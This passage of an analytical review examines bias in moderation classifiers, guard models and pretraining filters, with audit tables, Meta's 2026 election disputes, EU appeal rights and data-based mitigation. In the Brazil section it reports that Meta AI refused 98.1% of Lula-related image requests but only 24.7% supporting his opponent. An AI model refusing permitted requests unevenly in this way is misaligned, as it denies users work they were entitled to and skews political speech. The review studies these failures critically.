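*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes two early audits of Perspective, both from 2021. Dias Oliva and colleagues found that it over-moderated LGBTQ communities and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate). Röttger and colleagues, using their HateCheck tests, found no systematic bias against particular groups but frequent errors on counter-speech and on slurs reclaimed by the groups they target.

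Hartmann and colleagues extended such tests to five services, sending them more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, each with similar amounts of hateful and harmless text. Civil Comments has fairly long texts, and HateXplain has short posts with explicit hate. SBIC has posts that imply stereotypes, and ToxiGen has mostly machine-written sentences that attack groups without slurs. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the false positive rate and the second is the share of hateful text the service missed.

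| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
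| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

The 33.2% figure for the share of hateful ToxiGen sentences that OpenAI's classifier missed is probably a misprint, because its published accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54%. For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the researchers kept only texts on which all annotators agreed, so error rates on ordinary comments are probably higher.

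The researchers next swapped 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". Harmless sentences scored 0.24 higher on average with "gay" than with "straight". Amazon's service had the largest gaps overall, for Muslim and Jewish terms, and OpenAI's had the smallest.

The result of a swap depends on the term chosen for comparison. Averaged over the five services, "Being Black is fun" scored 0.31, close to "Being White is fun" at 0.33 but well above "Being Male is fun" at 0.18. The word "white" seems to raise scores itself, so a comparison with it can suggest there is no bias even when "Black", "Asian" or "Latino" raises scores too.

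Google's results need particular caution. On ToxiGen, its service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless. Yet the swap test showed no comparable bias against Muslim terms, which Hartmann and colleagues found hard to reconcile with Google's high false positive rates.

Google's list of categories may explain both results. It includes "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Politics", which are topics, not harms. Hartmann and colleagues selected the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. If "Religion & belief" was one of these, almost any sentence about Judaism would count as flagged, and swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" would change little because both are religious terms. The results of Proebsting and colleagues fit this explanation, since Google's scores on the templates were equally inflated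 for Christian and non-Christian terms, at 2.16 times the overall level. A site that blocks everything Google scores highly will still lose harmless posts about religion, but the fault would lie in using a topic label as a harm score.

Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP to find out which words caused the errors. SHAP hides words in different combinations and measures each word's average effect on the score. Identity terms made up 26 of the 50 most influential groups of words in Google's false positives. The researchers also read 928 false positives from the five services. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% of Perspective's false positives and 27% of Microsoft's. For example, Microsoft's service flagged "latinos are NOT less intelligent than white americans". But the researchers judged 2–13% of each service's supposed false positives to be hateful, and were unsure about another 9–17%,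 so the table somewhat exaggerates over-moderation.

### Reasons for flags in nine identity groups

Proebsting and colleagues studied whether moderation would keep AI systems from telling stories about some groups. They tested Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Their benchmark, first posted in 2024, has about 544,000 short texts such as comments and tweets, and about 24,000 longer texts, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds.

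For services that return a yes-or-no flag, they define the speech suppression of a group i as

FPR_i / FPR

where FPR_i is the false positive rate for texts about the group and FPR the rate for all texts. For services that return only scores, they divide the median score of harmless texts about the group by the median for all harmless texts. A value above 1 means that the group fares worse than average.

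The highest ratio was 5.05, for OpenAI's flags on longer texts about men. The ratio for short texts about non-Christian religions was 2.19, but OpenAI wrongly flagged roughly 44% of those texts, compared with 15% of the longer texts about men. This is because its overall false positive rate was about 20% on short texts and 3% on longer ones. Anthropic's published figures can't all be right, since an overall rate of 60% and a ratio of 1.97 for white people would mean that it wrongly flagged 118% of the texts about them.

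The result for men probably has little to do with the mention of men. The researchers used Wikipedia's categories to help label films by group, and films in the "men" group may contain more violence. On the templates, where only the identity term changes, OpenAI's classifier did not wrongly flag any sentences about men. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that plot differences could explain some of the gaps on the longer texts.

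The evidence about non-Christian religions is stronger. Texts about these religions had about three times the odds of being wrongly flagged by OpenAI, four times by Anthropic and five times by Llama Guard, in a regression that controlled for text length, type of dataset and the other groups mentioned. Perspective and Google also gave such texts higher scores. The category combines Islam, Judaism and every other non-Christian religion, so the regression can't show which were most affected.

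Services that report a reason for each flag tended to flag harmless texts about disability as self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions as hate, and texts about both LGBT and straight people as sexual. A single toxicity score would not show these differences. They matter for fixing the errors because adding harmless examples to the hate category would do little to stop the self-harm category from flagging harmless texts about disability.

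### Pretraining filters and guard models

For their 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues collected 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and picked out sentences that mention a gender or a region of the world. They ran four pretraining filters and three guard models on those sentences. The table gives the share flagged by the guard models and two of the filters.

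| System | Mentions cisgender people | Mentions transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Slur list (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Sexual word list (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All three guards also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. For Llama Guard, the rates were 30.1% and 19.4%.

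It is unclear which sentences these rates describe. According to the paper's account of its method, they come from the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged. But the four filters' rates for cisgender people add up to only 77.3%. The sum would be at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged, so at least 22.7% of the sentences behind those rates had no flag. If the rates come mainly from flagged sentences, they are weak evidence of how guards treat ordinary text.

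The rates for the sexual word list help show how much of the gap could come from sexual content, the alternative explanation raised earlier. Suppose that a guard treats both groups identically and reacts only to whether a sentence contains a listed sexual word. Its flag rate for a group is then

s·a + (1 − s)·b

where s is the share of the group's sentences with a listed word, a the guard's flag rate for those sentences, and b its flag rate for the rest. With a = 60.5% and b = 7.1%, the formula gives MD-Judge's rates for both groups exactly. With a = 88.6% and b = 1.3%, it gives Qwen3Guard's to within 0.1 points. Sexual vocabulary could therefore account for the whole gap in both guards.

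Vocabulary can explain at most 12.5 points of Llama Guard's 16.6-point gap. Even if Llama Guard flagged only sentences containing a listed word, the formula predicts that it would flag 34.0% of sentences about transgender people, about 4 points below the actual rate.

This calculation shows a possible cause but doesn't establish it. The word list agreed only moderately with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard (0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the real pattern is probably less clear-cut. Stranisci and colleagues note that lists of sexual words also remove harmless writing by queer people and sex educators. A guard that makes the same error would remove more harmless text about transgender people even if it ignored the word "transgender". A fair comparison would match sentences about both groups for sexual content and then have people label them.

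The most extreme result is for Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention it and 26.2% of those that mention other regions. The paper doesn't give the sample size for Central America, only a minimum of 50 sentences per region. The sample must have had at least 445 sentences, because two of the filters flagged 0.2% and 0.4% of them, and no smaller sample could produce both figures.

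The source of these sentences is a bigger problem than their number. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of them, far more than it would flag in ordinary writing about Guatemala or Panama. Most probably come from pornographic or escort pages, perhaps from a few sites that repeat the same text. The confidence intervals for the flag rates don't account for such repetition because they assume that every sentence is independent. The result may therefore mostly reflect a few web pages and be almost no evidence of how Llama Guard classifies text about Central Americans.

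Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students check 500 sentences by hand. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guards flagged. These percentages are shares of the flagged sentences, not of the harmless ones, so they are not false positive rates. The sample also deliberately included extra sentences on which filters and guards disagreed, so the percentages don't estimate how many flags are wrong in general.

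Suppose a guard flags 1,000 sentences and a filter also flags 700 of them. If people would keep 70% of those 700 and 95% of the other 300, they would keep 77.5% of all 1,000. In a sample with four sentences flagged only by the guard for every one flagged by both, they would keep 90%.

The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, whereas the guards decide whether a text breaks a policy. One reason the students gave for keeping an advert for "call girls" was the visibility of sex workers. A guard that flags the same advert as sexual content may be following its rules correctly. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, though more annotators from different backgrounds might have judged them differently. The hand check is good evidence that guards flag a lot of text that some people would keep in training data, but it doesn't show how much of that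 text is harmless under the guards' own policies.

### Missed harm

Proebsting and colleagues deliberately measured only wrongful flags, so a service that never flagged anything would have had no errors in their benchmark. But *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guard models miss harm more often than they flag harmless content, and Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern on the Taiwanese prompts described earlier.

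Whether classifiers wrongly flag harmless text more often than they miss hate depends heavily on the test. On HateXplain, where the language is explicit, all five services in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues had higher false positive rates than miss rates. On ToxiGen, where the hate is implied, four of the five had higher miss rates. Some services flag a harmless sentence because it contains the word "gay" and also miss an insult that avoids such words.

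When most comments are harmless, a classifier can wrongly flag more comments than it misses, even if its error rate is lower on harmless comments than on harmful ones. Suppose a site gets a million comments and 8% are toxic, as in Borkan and colleagues' data. At its error rates on Civil Comments, Perspective would miss about 16,700 toxic comments and wrongly flag about 30,400 harmless ones.

### Protest and activism

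These audits cover identity far more thoroughly than politics. Hartmann and colleagues tested eight marginalised groups, and Proebsting and colleagues tested nine identity groups. Stranisci and colleagues looked at gender and region and left political belief for future work. None of the three measured a false positive rate for texts about protest or activism. Prabhakaran and colleagues' name swaps and the experiment that attributed comments to politicians come closer, but both tested the effect of who appears in a text, not of what that person campaigns for.

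Proebsting and colleagues read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring short texts for each service and noted their subjects. Politics came up in 42 of the 50 texts for OpenAI, 35 for Anthropic, 26 for Llama Guard, 25 for Google and 6 for Perspective. They concluded that wrongly suppressed speech is often political.

These counts don't establish that political texts are more likely to be flagged, because the researchers did not count how many of all the harmless texts were political. If half were, OpenAI's 42 out of 50 would mean that a harmless political text was about five times as likely to be flagged as any other harmless text, but if 84% were, there would be no difference. Reading 50 harmless texts that OpenAI had not flagged would have given a rough answer. Google has a "Politics" category, so at least some of its 25 may be correct topic labels.

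The web audit contains a similar hint. "Politically Sensitive Topics" accounted for 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's unsafe verdicts on sentences that no filter had flagged. The two students gave the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 sentences, and slanted political framing as a reason to remove 17. All three guards flagged one of the 54, which accused the Democrats of letting in foreigners to win votes. That sentence isn't a clear false positive, because some people would call it a political opinion and others a conspiracy theory.

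Existing methods would work for protest with little change. Raters could mark which comments in a large collection mention a protest, as they did for identity, and researchers could then calculate the BPSN AUC for those comments. A low value could still reflect angrier writing about protests rather than bias in the classifier. Researchers could test for political bias more directly by changing only the cause, for example by comparing "Thousands joined the climate march on Saturday" with the same sentence about an anti-abortion march. Replacing "march" with "concert" would test the effect of protest itself, though a few readers might reasonably expect more trouble at one than at the other.

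## What biased scores do to speech on platforms and to training data

Audits count wrongful flags, but the effect of a flag depends on the platform. Companies often attach several actions to one score. For example, a platform might remove posts that score above 0.9, show posts above 0.7 to fewer people, and take advertising off posts above 0.5. A harmless post about a march that should score 0.4 but scores 0.6 would lose its advertising, and one that should score 0.6 but scores 0.8 would also lose part of its audience. The author may never find out, and so never appeal, because a post that few people were shown looks much like a post that few people liked.

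### Ten million posts about a protest

Suppose 500,000 people each write 20 harmless posts about a weekend of protests, for a total of 10 million posts. The platform removes every post its classifier flags and limits any account with three removals. Users appeal 5% of the removals, and reviewers restore 60% of the appealed posts. The table compares false positive rates (FPRs) of 2% and 3%.

| | FPR of 2% | FPR of 3% |
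|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Removals appealed | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Posts restored | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Posts that stay down | 194,000 | 291,000 |
| People who lose at least one post | 166,000 | 228,000 |
| Accounts limited | 3,500 | 10,500 |

Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point removes another 100,000 harmless posts, and 97,000 of them stay down. Removals rise by half, but the number of limited accounts triples, because an account is limited only after three removals.

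The last two rows are calculated as if errors were spread randomly across posts, but association bias concentrates them on certain authors. If the classifier reacts to a word that a tenth of the authors use in every post, all 200,000 wrongful removals in the first column could fall on those 50,000 people, with the overall FPR still at 2%. Each of their posts would then have a 20% chance of removal, and the platform would limit about 40,000 accounts instead of 3,500.

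Restoring a post also doesn't undo the removal. An invitation to a Saturday march is of little use on Monday.

### Errors that companies explained

In May 2021, during clashes between Israeli police and Palestinians at the Al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, Instagram blocked hashtags and removed posts about the mosque. BuzzFeed News reported that Facebook, which owned Instagram, told employees that the moderation system had confused the mosque's name with that of a terrorist organisation. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy Facebook hired to examine its conduct that month, later reported that a contractor's employee had added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, which hid it from search. The employee had taken terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group.

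This error came from a careless rule written by a person, not from anything a classifier learned. The rule treated the name of a mosque as a sign of terrorism. It affects the people posting in the same way a learned association would, but it is much easier to fix, since someone can delete one line from a list.

BSR's report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), found that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Its systems had also proactively detected potentially violating posts at much higher rates in Arabic. BSR identified causes beyond the technical faults the company had blamed in May 2021, which included a worldwide bug affecting reshared posts in Instagram's Stories. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it over-moderated Arabic and under-moderated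 Hebrew. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because reviewers who didn't know the dialect well had labeled the data.

Some of the gap also came from Meta's policy, which forbids praising Hamas and other Palestinian groups that US law lists as terrorist organisations. This affects Arabic speakers more. BSR found no intentional bias against either side, but it did find several unintentional biases. Its figures combine the effects of the policy, the missing classifier and faulty labels, so the difference between the languages can't be attributed to any one of them.

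TikTok made a simpler error two months later. Ziggi Tyler, a Black creator, filmed what happened as he edited his profile in the Creator Marketplace, where advertisers look for people to hire. The service rejected phrases such as "Black Lives Matter" and "Black success" as inappropriate but accepted "white supremacy". TikTok apologised and told the news site Recode that a filter for phrases associated with hate speech had ignored word order. Tyler's profile contained "Black" and "audience", which contains the letters "die".

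If that account is right, a filter designed to catch calls to kill Black people wrongly flagged a sentence about who watches Tyler's videos, penalising the group it was meant to protect. Tyler lost a chance of advertising work, although the filter removed no videos.

Conservatives had a similar complaint in July 2024, when Facebook put a fact-checking label on the genuine photograph of Donald Trump raising a fist after a gunman shot at him. Joel Kaplan, then Meta's vice-president for global policy, said fact-checkers had correctly labelled a doctored version in which the Secret Service agents were smiling, and Meta's software had then copied the label to images it classified as nearly identical, including the original. This explanation is plausible because the two pictures differ only in a few faces. The software would presumably have made the same mistake with a doctored picture of a Democrat,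 so the error does not show bias against Trump.

### No Kings and the Florida account

Three disputes over Meta's automation broke out in October 2026, during election campaigns in the United States and Brazil. Each began with complaints from the left.

On 17 October, the No Kings coalition held a national day of protests against the Trump administration and urged people to vote early. Its Instagram account disappeared at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time and stayed down for about 90 minutes, according to the organisers. Meta's explanation changed overnight, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he wrote that network security systems had detected "a Claude tool reading profiles, posts, and hashtags" in intense bursts,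 misclassified it as a bot, and wrongly taken the account offline. Meta apologised.

A system like the one Stone described reacts to traffic and can work without analysing what an account posts. Protest organisers' accounts attract sudden bursts of activity on the day of a protest, so such a system could suspend them more often than business accounts such as a bakery's. That would be a serious fault in an election season, but it is not association bias in a harm score, and retraining a toxicity classifier would not fix it.

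Stone's explanation may be incomplete. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the coalition said the explanation did not "add up" and that people had also reported trouble finding posts about No Kings and early voting. A security system that suspended one account for its traffic would not explain those reports. But reports collected after a well-known suspension are weak evidence of suppression, since people who would normally blame a slow connection may blame Meta. Logs showing how the same system treated other accounts with similar bursts of traffic, including conservative ones, would be much better evidence.

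The Oversight Board (2026), an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, accepted that the suspension was an error and asked why nobody had prevented it. No Kings was not in cross-check, a Meta programme that can require human review before the company acts against important civic accounts.

Ten days later, Instagram suspended "Latinos con Angie", an account belonging to Angie Nixon, the Democratic Senate candidate in Florida, while her campaign was posting from a rally for Puerto Rican voters. The election was a week away. The notice cited Meta's rules on "account integrity", and the account returned after about an hour. Wallace reports that Meta again blamed an error in its systems.

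Ferguson (2026), in *Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate's Instagram Page?*, discussed the suspension alongside the other two disputes and Meta's donations to Trump's inauguration and White House ballroom funds. The 50501 Movement, which organises protests against Trump, argued that the two American suspensions together suggest that neither was a mistake. Two cases can't support that conclusion, because Meta suspends many accounts and the suspension of a Senate candidate's account in the last week of a campaign is bound to make the news. "Account integrity" also concerns how an account behaves and who runs it, and the notice doesn't mention any particular post or action, so it doesn't show whether a classifier misread a post about Latino voters.

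### Lula's campaign in Brazil

The Brazilian dispute produced much better evidence of unequal treatment. On 10 October, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The complaints covered several systems.

- Meta had restricted Lula's advertising accounts. The Oversight Board attributes this to overenforcement of Meta's fraud policies.
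- Instagram had limited recommendations of some posts. Meta blamed a "technical limit" on posts that several accounts publish together, according to Correio do Brasil's *Meta diz ao TSE adotar regras iguais para Lula e Flávio* (2026).
- Automatic translation had turned "Flávio, future prisoner!!" into "Flávio future president!!". The Portuguese words *presidiário* and *presidente* look alike, and "future president" is the commoner phrase in a campaign, so a translation model could easily make this mistake for any candidate. Translating the same sentence with Lula's name would have tested that.
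- Users reported that Meta AI, the company's assistant, made campaign images for Flávio Bolsonaro and refused to make them for Lula.

Meta first called the accusations from Lula's campaign "simply false", according to Veja's *TSE questiona Meta depois de campanha de Lula apontar 'interferência' nas eleições* (2026). Four days later it promised to change its AI, according to Prazeres and Toledo's *Meta promete mudança em sua IA após acusações de favorecimento* (2026).

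The complaint about images is the closest to the tests in the research literature because it involves a name swap. Projeto Comprova's *Meta AI gerou imagem com o nome de Flávio* (2026), a fact-check by several Brazilian newsrooms, found that Meta AI granted a request with one candidate's name and refused the same request about the other. Meta's own figures, which it gave the court, show that Meta AI refused 98.1% of image requests related to Lula and 24.7% of those supporting Flávio Bolsonaro, according to Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*. The two sets of requests may have differed in content, but probably not enough to explain a 73-point gap.

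The gap still doesn't show what caused it. Jornal de Brasília's *IA da Meta diz ter tomado medidas, mas continua criando imagens* (2026) reports that Meta said it had strengthened restrictions on election images, including those requested with candidates' names and ballot numbers. Meta therefore seems to have had a deliberate rule against such images. Under that rule, the refusals for Lula were correct, and the mistake was allowing three quarters of the requests for the other side. One guess is that Meta used a list of forbidden names, which could catch the distinctive "Lula" but miss "Flávio", a common first name. A learned association or an employee's decision could also produce the same numbers.

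Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that this explanation was weakened because the errors varied by candidate. But technical errors can vary by candidate, as the example of the names shows. The variation does rule out Meta's claim of equal treatment, at least for images. Folha de S. Paulo also reported internal messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's didn't.

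Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Its complaint should be judged like Lula's, by whether similar posts, advertisements or requests from the other side were treated better. The refusal figures weaken the complaint, but they cover only one tool, Meta AI, which still refused a quarter of the requests for Bolsonaro.

Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes. On 10 November, the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais (three days at 500,000 reais and six at a million) for late and incomplete compliance with its orders. Marco Aurélio Bellizze, who wrote the decision, acknowledged that Meta had taken steps to reduce the difference in image requests but found no proof of identical treatment. He also declined to find that Meta had deliberately tried to unbalance the election, a finding that would have required "robust"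 proof of intent in a separate proceeding. The court kept Meta's technical documents on its algorithms secret, so outside researchers can't use them to look for the cause of the difference.

### Meta's claim of fewer mistakes

Meta defends its new AI systems by saying that they make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. That reduction in mistakes would matter, since the AI would make 87,000 mistakes on a set of cases where human reviewers make 100,000.

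The total number of mistakes can still go up. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision makes about as many as before once it takes 15% more decisions, and Meta can afford more decisions when automated review is cheap. Some users could also fare worse even if the total fell. If the 100,000 human errors include 5,000 on Arabic political posts, the AI could make 10,000 errors on those posts and still make 87,000 in all. To answer this objection, Meta would have to publish figures on wrongful removals by language and subject. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish metrics on its election work. The Board says that Meta still publishes mostly counts of activity, such as the number of accounts removed.

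Meta employees doubt the change for related reasons. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation, describes "skeleton teams" after layoffs that cut some groups by half or two thirds. Employees complained that users had few ways to appeal, in addition to the wrongful removals in languages other than English mentioned earlier. Some added that opaque AI could hide contentious decisions. Meta denied any political bias and said that users can appeal. The employees see errors that outsiders don't, but they are not neutral judges of a system that has just replaced their colleagues.

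Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the monthly rate in 2025. The count includes only takedowns the group learned of, and more people may have reported theirs as the subject became better known. It also doesn't separate wrongful takedowns caused by AI from those with other causes.

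Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, gives an example of how a single case can mislead. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Juneteenth commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, so someone who didn't know about the hack might count the deletion as an instance of bias against Black organisers. Meta also said that its older tools, not its new AI, had made all five bans the New York Times had asked about. If so, those bans reflect badly on Meta's moderation but are not evidence against the new systems.

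### News pages that lose advertising

A classifier can reduce a publisher's advertising income even if no platform removes or restricts its articles. Many advertisers pay "brand safety" companies to keep their advertisements away from pages about violence, drugs, hate and similar subjects. These companies use software that rates the risk of an article's title and text in each category. When a reader opens the page, an automated auction sells the advertising space, and an advertiser's bidding software does not bid if the advertiser's rules exclude pages with that rating. With fewer bidders, the publisher usually gets a lower price for the space.

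For *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026) collected ratings by three leading companies, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Oracle, for 4,352 articles on 51 news domains. Of the articles with ratings, 44% were rated unsafe by at least one company. For sites that focus on general and breaking news, the share was 52%. Oracle rated one Forbes story about crime unsafe, Integral Ad Science rated it unsafe with a low risk of violence, and DoubleVerify rated it safe.

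Two companies disagreed about whether an article was safe in 23% of cases, and three companies disagreed in 42%. Most of that rise is arithmetic. With only two possible ratings, any disagreement among three companies means that two of the three pairs disagree, so if each pair disagrees 23% of the time, the three will disagree 34% of the time. Disagreement was much more common among articles that at least one company rated unsafe in a given category. Ratings conflicted for 87% of the articles flagged for hate speech and 57% of those flagged for death and injury.

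These conflicts may come from different rules. One company may use "hate speech" to mean articles that contain it and another to mean articles about it, so both ratings could be correct. Different rules between companies don't explain some errors, such as Integral Ad Science rating the same article unsafe for "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" and safe for "Drugs".

An advertiser may also have a sensible reason to keep a holiday advertisement away from a report on a massacre, so the 44% is not a false positive rate. Smith and colleagues did not test whether the ratings favour one party or penalise mentions of particular groups. They do cite an earlier study of a tool that used a word list containing "gay" and "queer" to rate whether social media creators were "family friendly". That study found the tool systematically biased against LGBTQ creators.

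Estimates of the cost are old and rough. Smith and colleagues cite a 2020 CHEQ report, which estimated that American news publishers earned $12 billion from digital advertising in 2019 and lost another $2.8 billion to mistaken or overcautious keyword blocking. CHEQ was selling an alternative to keyword blocking, so it had a reason to make the loss look large. The three companies now describe their tools as AI, but the amount of disagreement suggests that better language models have not made the ratings dependable.

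### What filters remove from training data

Wrongful flags can also shape later classifiers. A platform might train its next classifier on its own past decisions, treating every removal that nobody successfully appealed as an example of harm. In the Wikipedia data discussed earlier, "gay" occurred in 29 toxic and 21 harmless comments out of every 10,000. If an old classifier had wrongly removed seven of those 21 and the platform relabelled them as toxic, the new training set would have 36 toxic and 14 harmless comments with the word. The share labelled toxic would rise from 58% to 72%, and the word's weight from 2.5 to 3.2. The next classifier would then remove more harmless comments, adding more false examples of harm to the training data. Even if the platform left the seven comments out of the training set instead of relabelling them, the weight would rise to 3.0.

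Pretraining filters have a less predictable effect because they remove both hostile and harmless text. A filter that mostly removes insults containing "gay" could weaken the word's link to abuse in the remaining data, while one that mostly removes health pages and personal stories containing the word would strengthen it.

The best-known example is C4, a large collection of web text that Google made to train its T5 language model. Google discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted a sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 groups by content. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. In the samples the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages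 that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

They also estimated each page's most likely dialect.

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

Filtering left 58 of every 100 pages in African American English and about 94 of every 100 in White-aligned English, so the ratio of the first to the second fell by 38%. Part of this could be a real difference in content, since song lyrics, for instance, may use both African American English and many listed words. The model that estimated dialect was also developed on tweets and may misjudge longer web pages. But a word list cannot distinguish an insult from a friendly use of the same word, so it will remove more harmless text from any dialect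 where such uses are common. The 2026 audit of pretraining filters found the same kind of list still in use.

Image datasets use a different filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines DataComp, a project that starts from 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web. Like LAION-5B, its standard method uses CLIP to score how similar each image is to its caption and keeps only the highest-scoring pairs. DataComp keeps the top 30%, which means a cosine similarity above 0.243 with the larger of two CLIP models. This is meant to remove pairs whose captions don't describe the image, such as "image1" or an advertising slogan.

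This filter doesn't measure harm, so its errors aren't association bias as defined here. But a caption can also score low because CLIP represents its subject poorly. Hong and colleagues used automated methods to guess which groups the pairs related to, and found that the filter excluded data on LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men more often. It kept more data on Western countries than on others, and it favoured stock photographs and British and American news sites. Many sexual images remained after both this filter and an earlier one that was supposed to remove them.

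Some of the groups that lost more were already rare in the unfiltered data, a pattern Hong and colleagues call *exclusion amplification*. If a group accounts for 500 of 10,000 pairs, and the filter keeps 20% of its pairs and 30.5% of the rest, then 100 of its pairs and about 2,900 others remain, so its share falls from 5% to 3.3%. If a new CLIP model trained on the filtered data had the same bias and was used to filter another collection where the group's share was 3.3%, that share would fall to 2.2%.

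Hong and colleagues measured one round of filtering, so the second step is an extrapolation, but a plausible one. Open versions of CLIP and image generators such as Stable Diffusion have been trained on data selected by OpenAI's original CLIP. Whatever that model failed to recognise in 2021 became scarcer in later models' training data. A harm filter built on those later models would have fewer harmless pictures of these groups to compare with the hostile ones.

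### Rights to reasons and appeal in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some protection against wrongful flags. Article 17 requires companies that host users' content to explain most restrictions, including removals, reduced visibility, loss of payments and suspended accounts. The explanation must state the facts behind the decision, the law or rule applied, and whether the company used automated means. Just citing "account integrity", as in the explanation Nixon received in Florida, would probably not be enough.

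Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from both articles.

These rights are relevant to a case that Constantin describes. Meta flagged for deletion the accounts of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal and has nearly a million followers. A week later, it rejected Hanson's appeal with the words "You cannot request another review of this decision." If no qualified person supervised that rejection, it broke the Act. Although the message implied otherwise, Hanson could still have gone to an outside body.

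The Act protects people in their dealings with a platform. A newspaper will usually get no statement of reasons if it loses advertising bids because a filter misclassified an article on its own site, nor will someone whose web page was discarded by a pretraining filter.

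## Ways to reduce the bias and what they cost

Developers can change the training data, the training method, or the way a system uses the finished score. Jigsaw started with the data.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages to their 127,820 Wikipedia comments, an increase of 3.6%. For each term that was overrepresented in toxic comments, they added enough passages containing it to bring the toxic share of comments with that term down to the toxic share of the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They labelled 1,000 passages as a check and found that 99.5% were harmless.

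Their published word frequencies show roughly how many passages each term needed. About 370 toxic and 270 harmless comments contained "gay". Matching the overall toxicity rate of 9.6% would take about 3,500 harmless comments, so roughly 3,200 were missing. The same calculation for the other published terms gives a total of about 4,900, close to the number actually added, although it doesn't account for length or for passages that contain several terms. In a classifier that uses only the word, these additions would lower the weight of "gay" from 2.5 to about zero.

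The researchers measured the effect on their template sentences by adding up the absolute differences between the false positive rate for each of 50 identity terms and the overall rate. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94. One model's total could not exceed 50, so the figures probably combine the ten training runs of each model. If so, the average term's rate was about 15 percentage points from the overall rate before the change and 11 points after it. Adding 4,620 randomly chosen article passages instead raised the total slightly, from 74.13 to 77.72, so the improvement came from the choice of passages.

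The AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959, but comments with identity terms are so rare that this figure would hardly change even if the model began to miss attacks on gay people. The model's misses on the templates did not become more uneven across identity terms, but the toxic templates are blatant ("I hate all…"), so they provide little evidence about veiled attacks. Jigsaw's later retraining of Perspective also helped much less on real comments than on templates.

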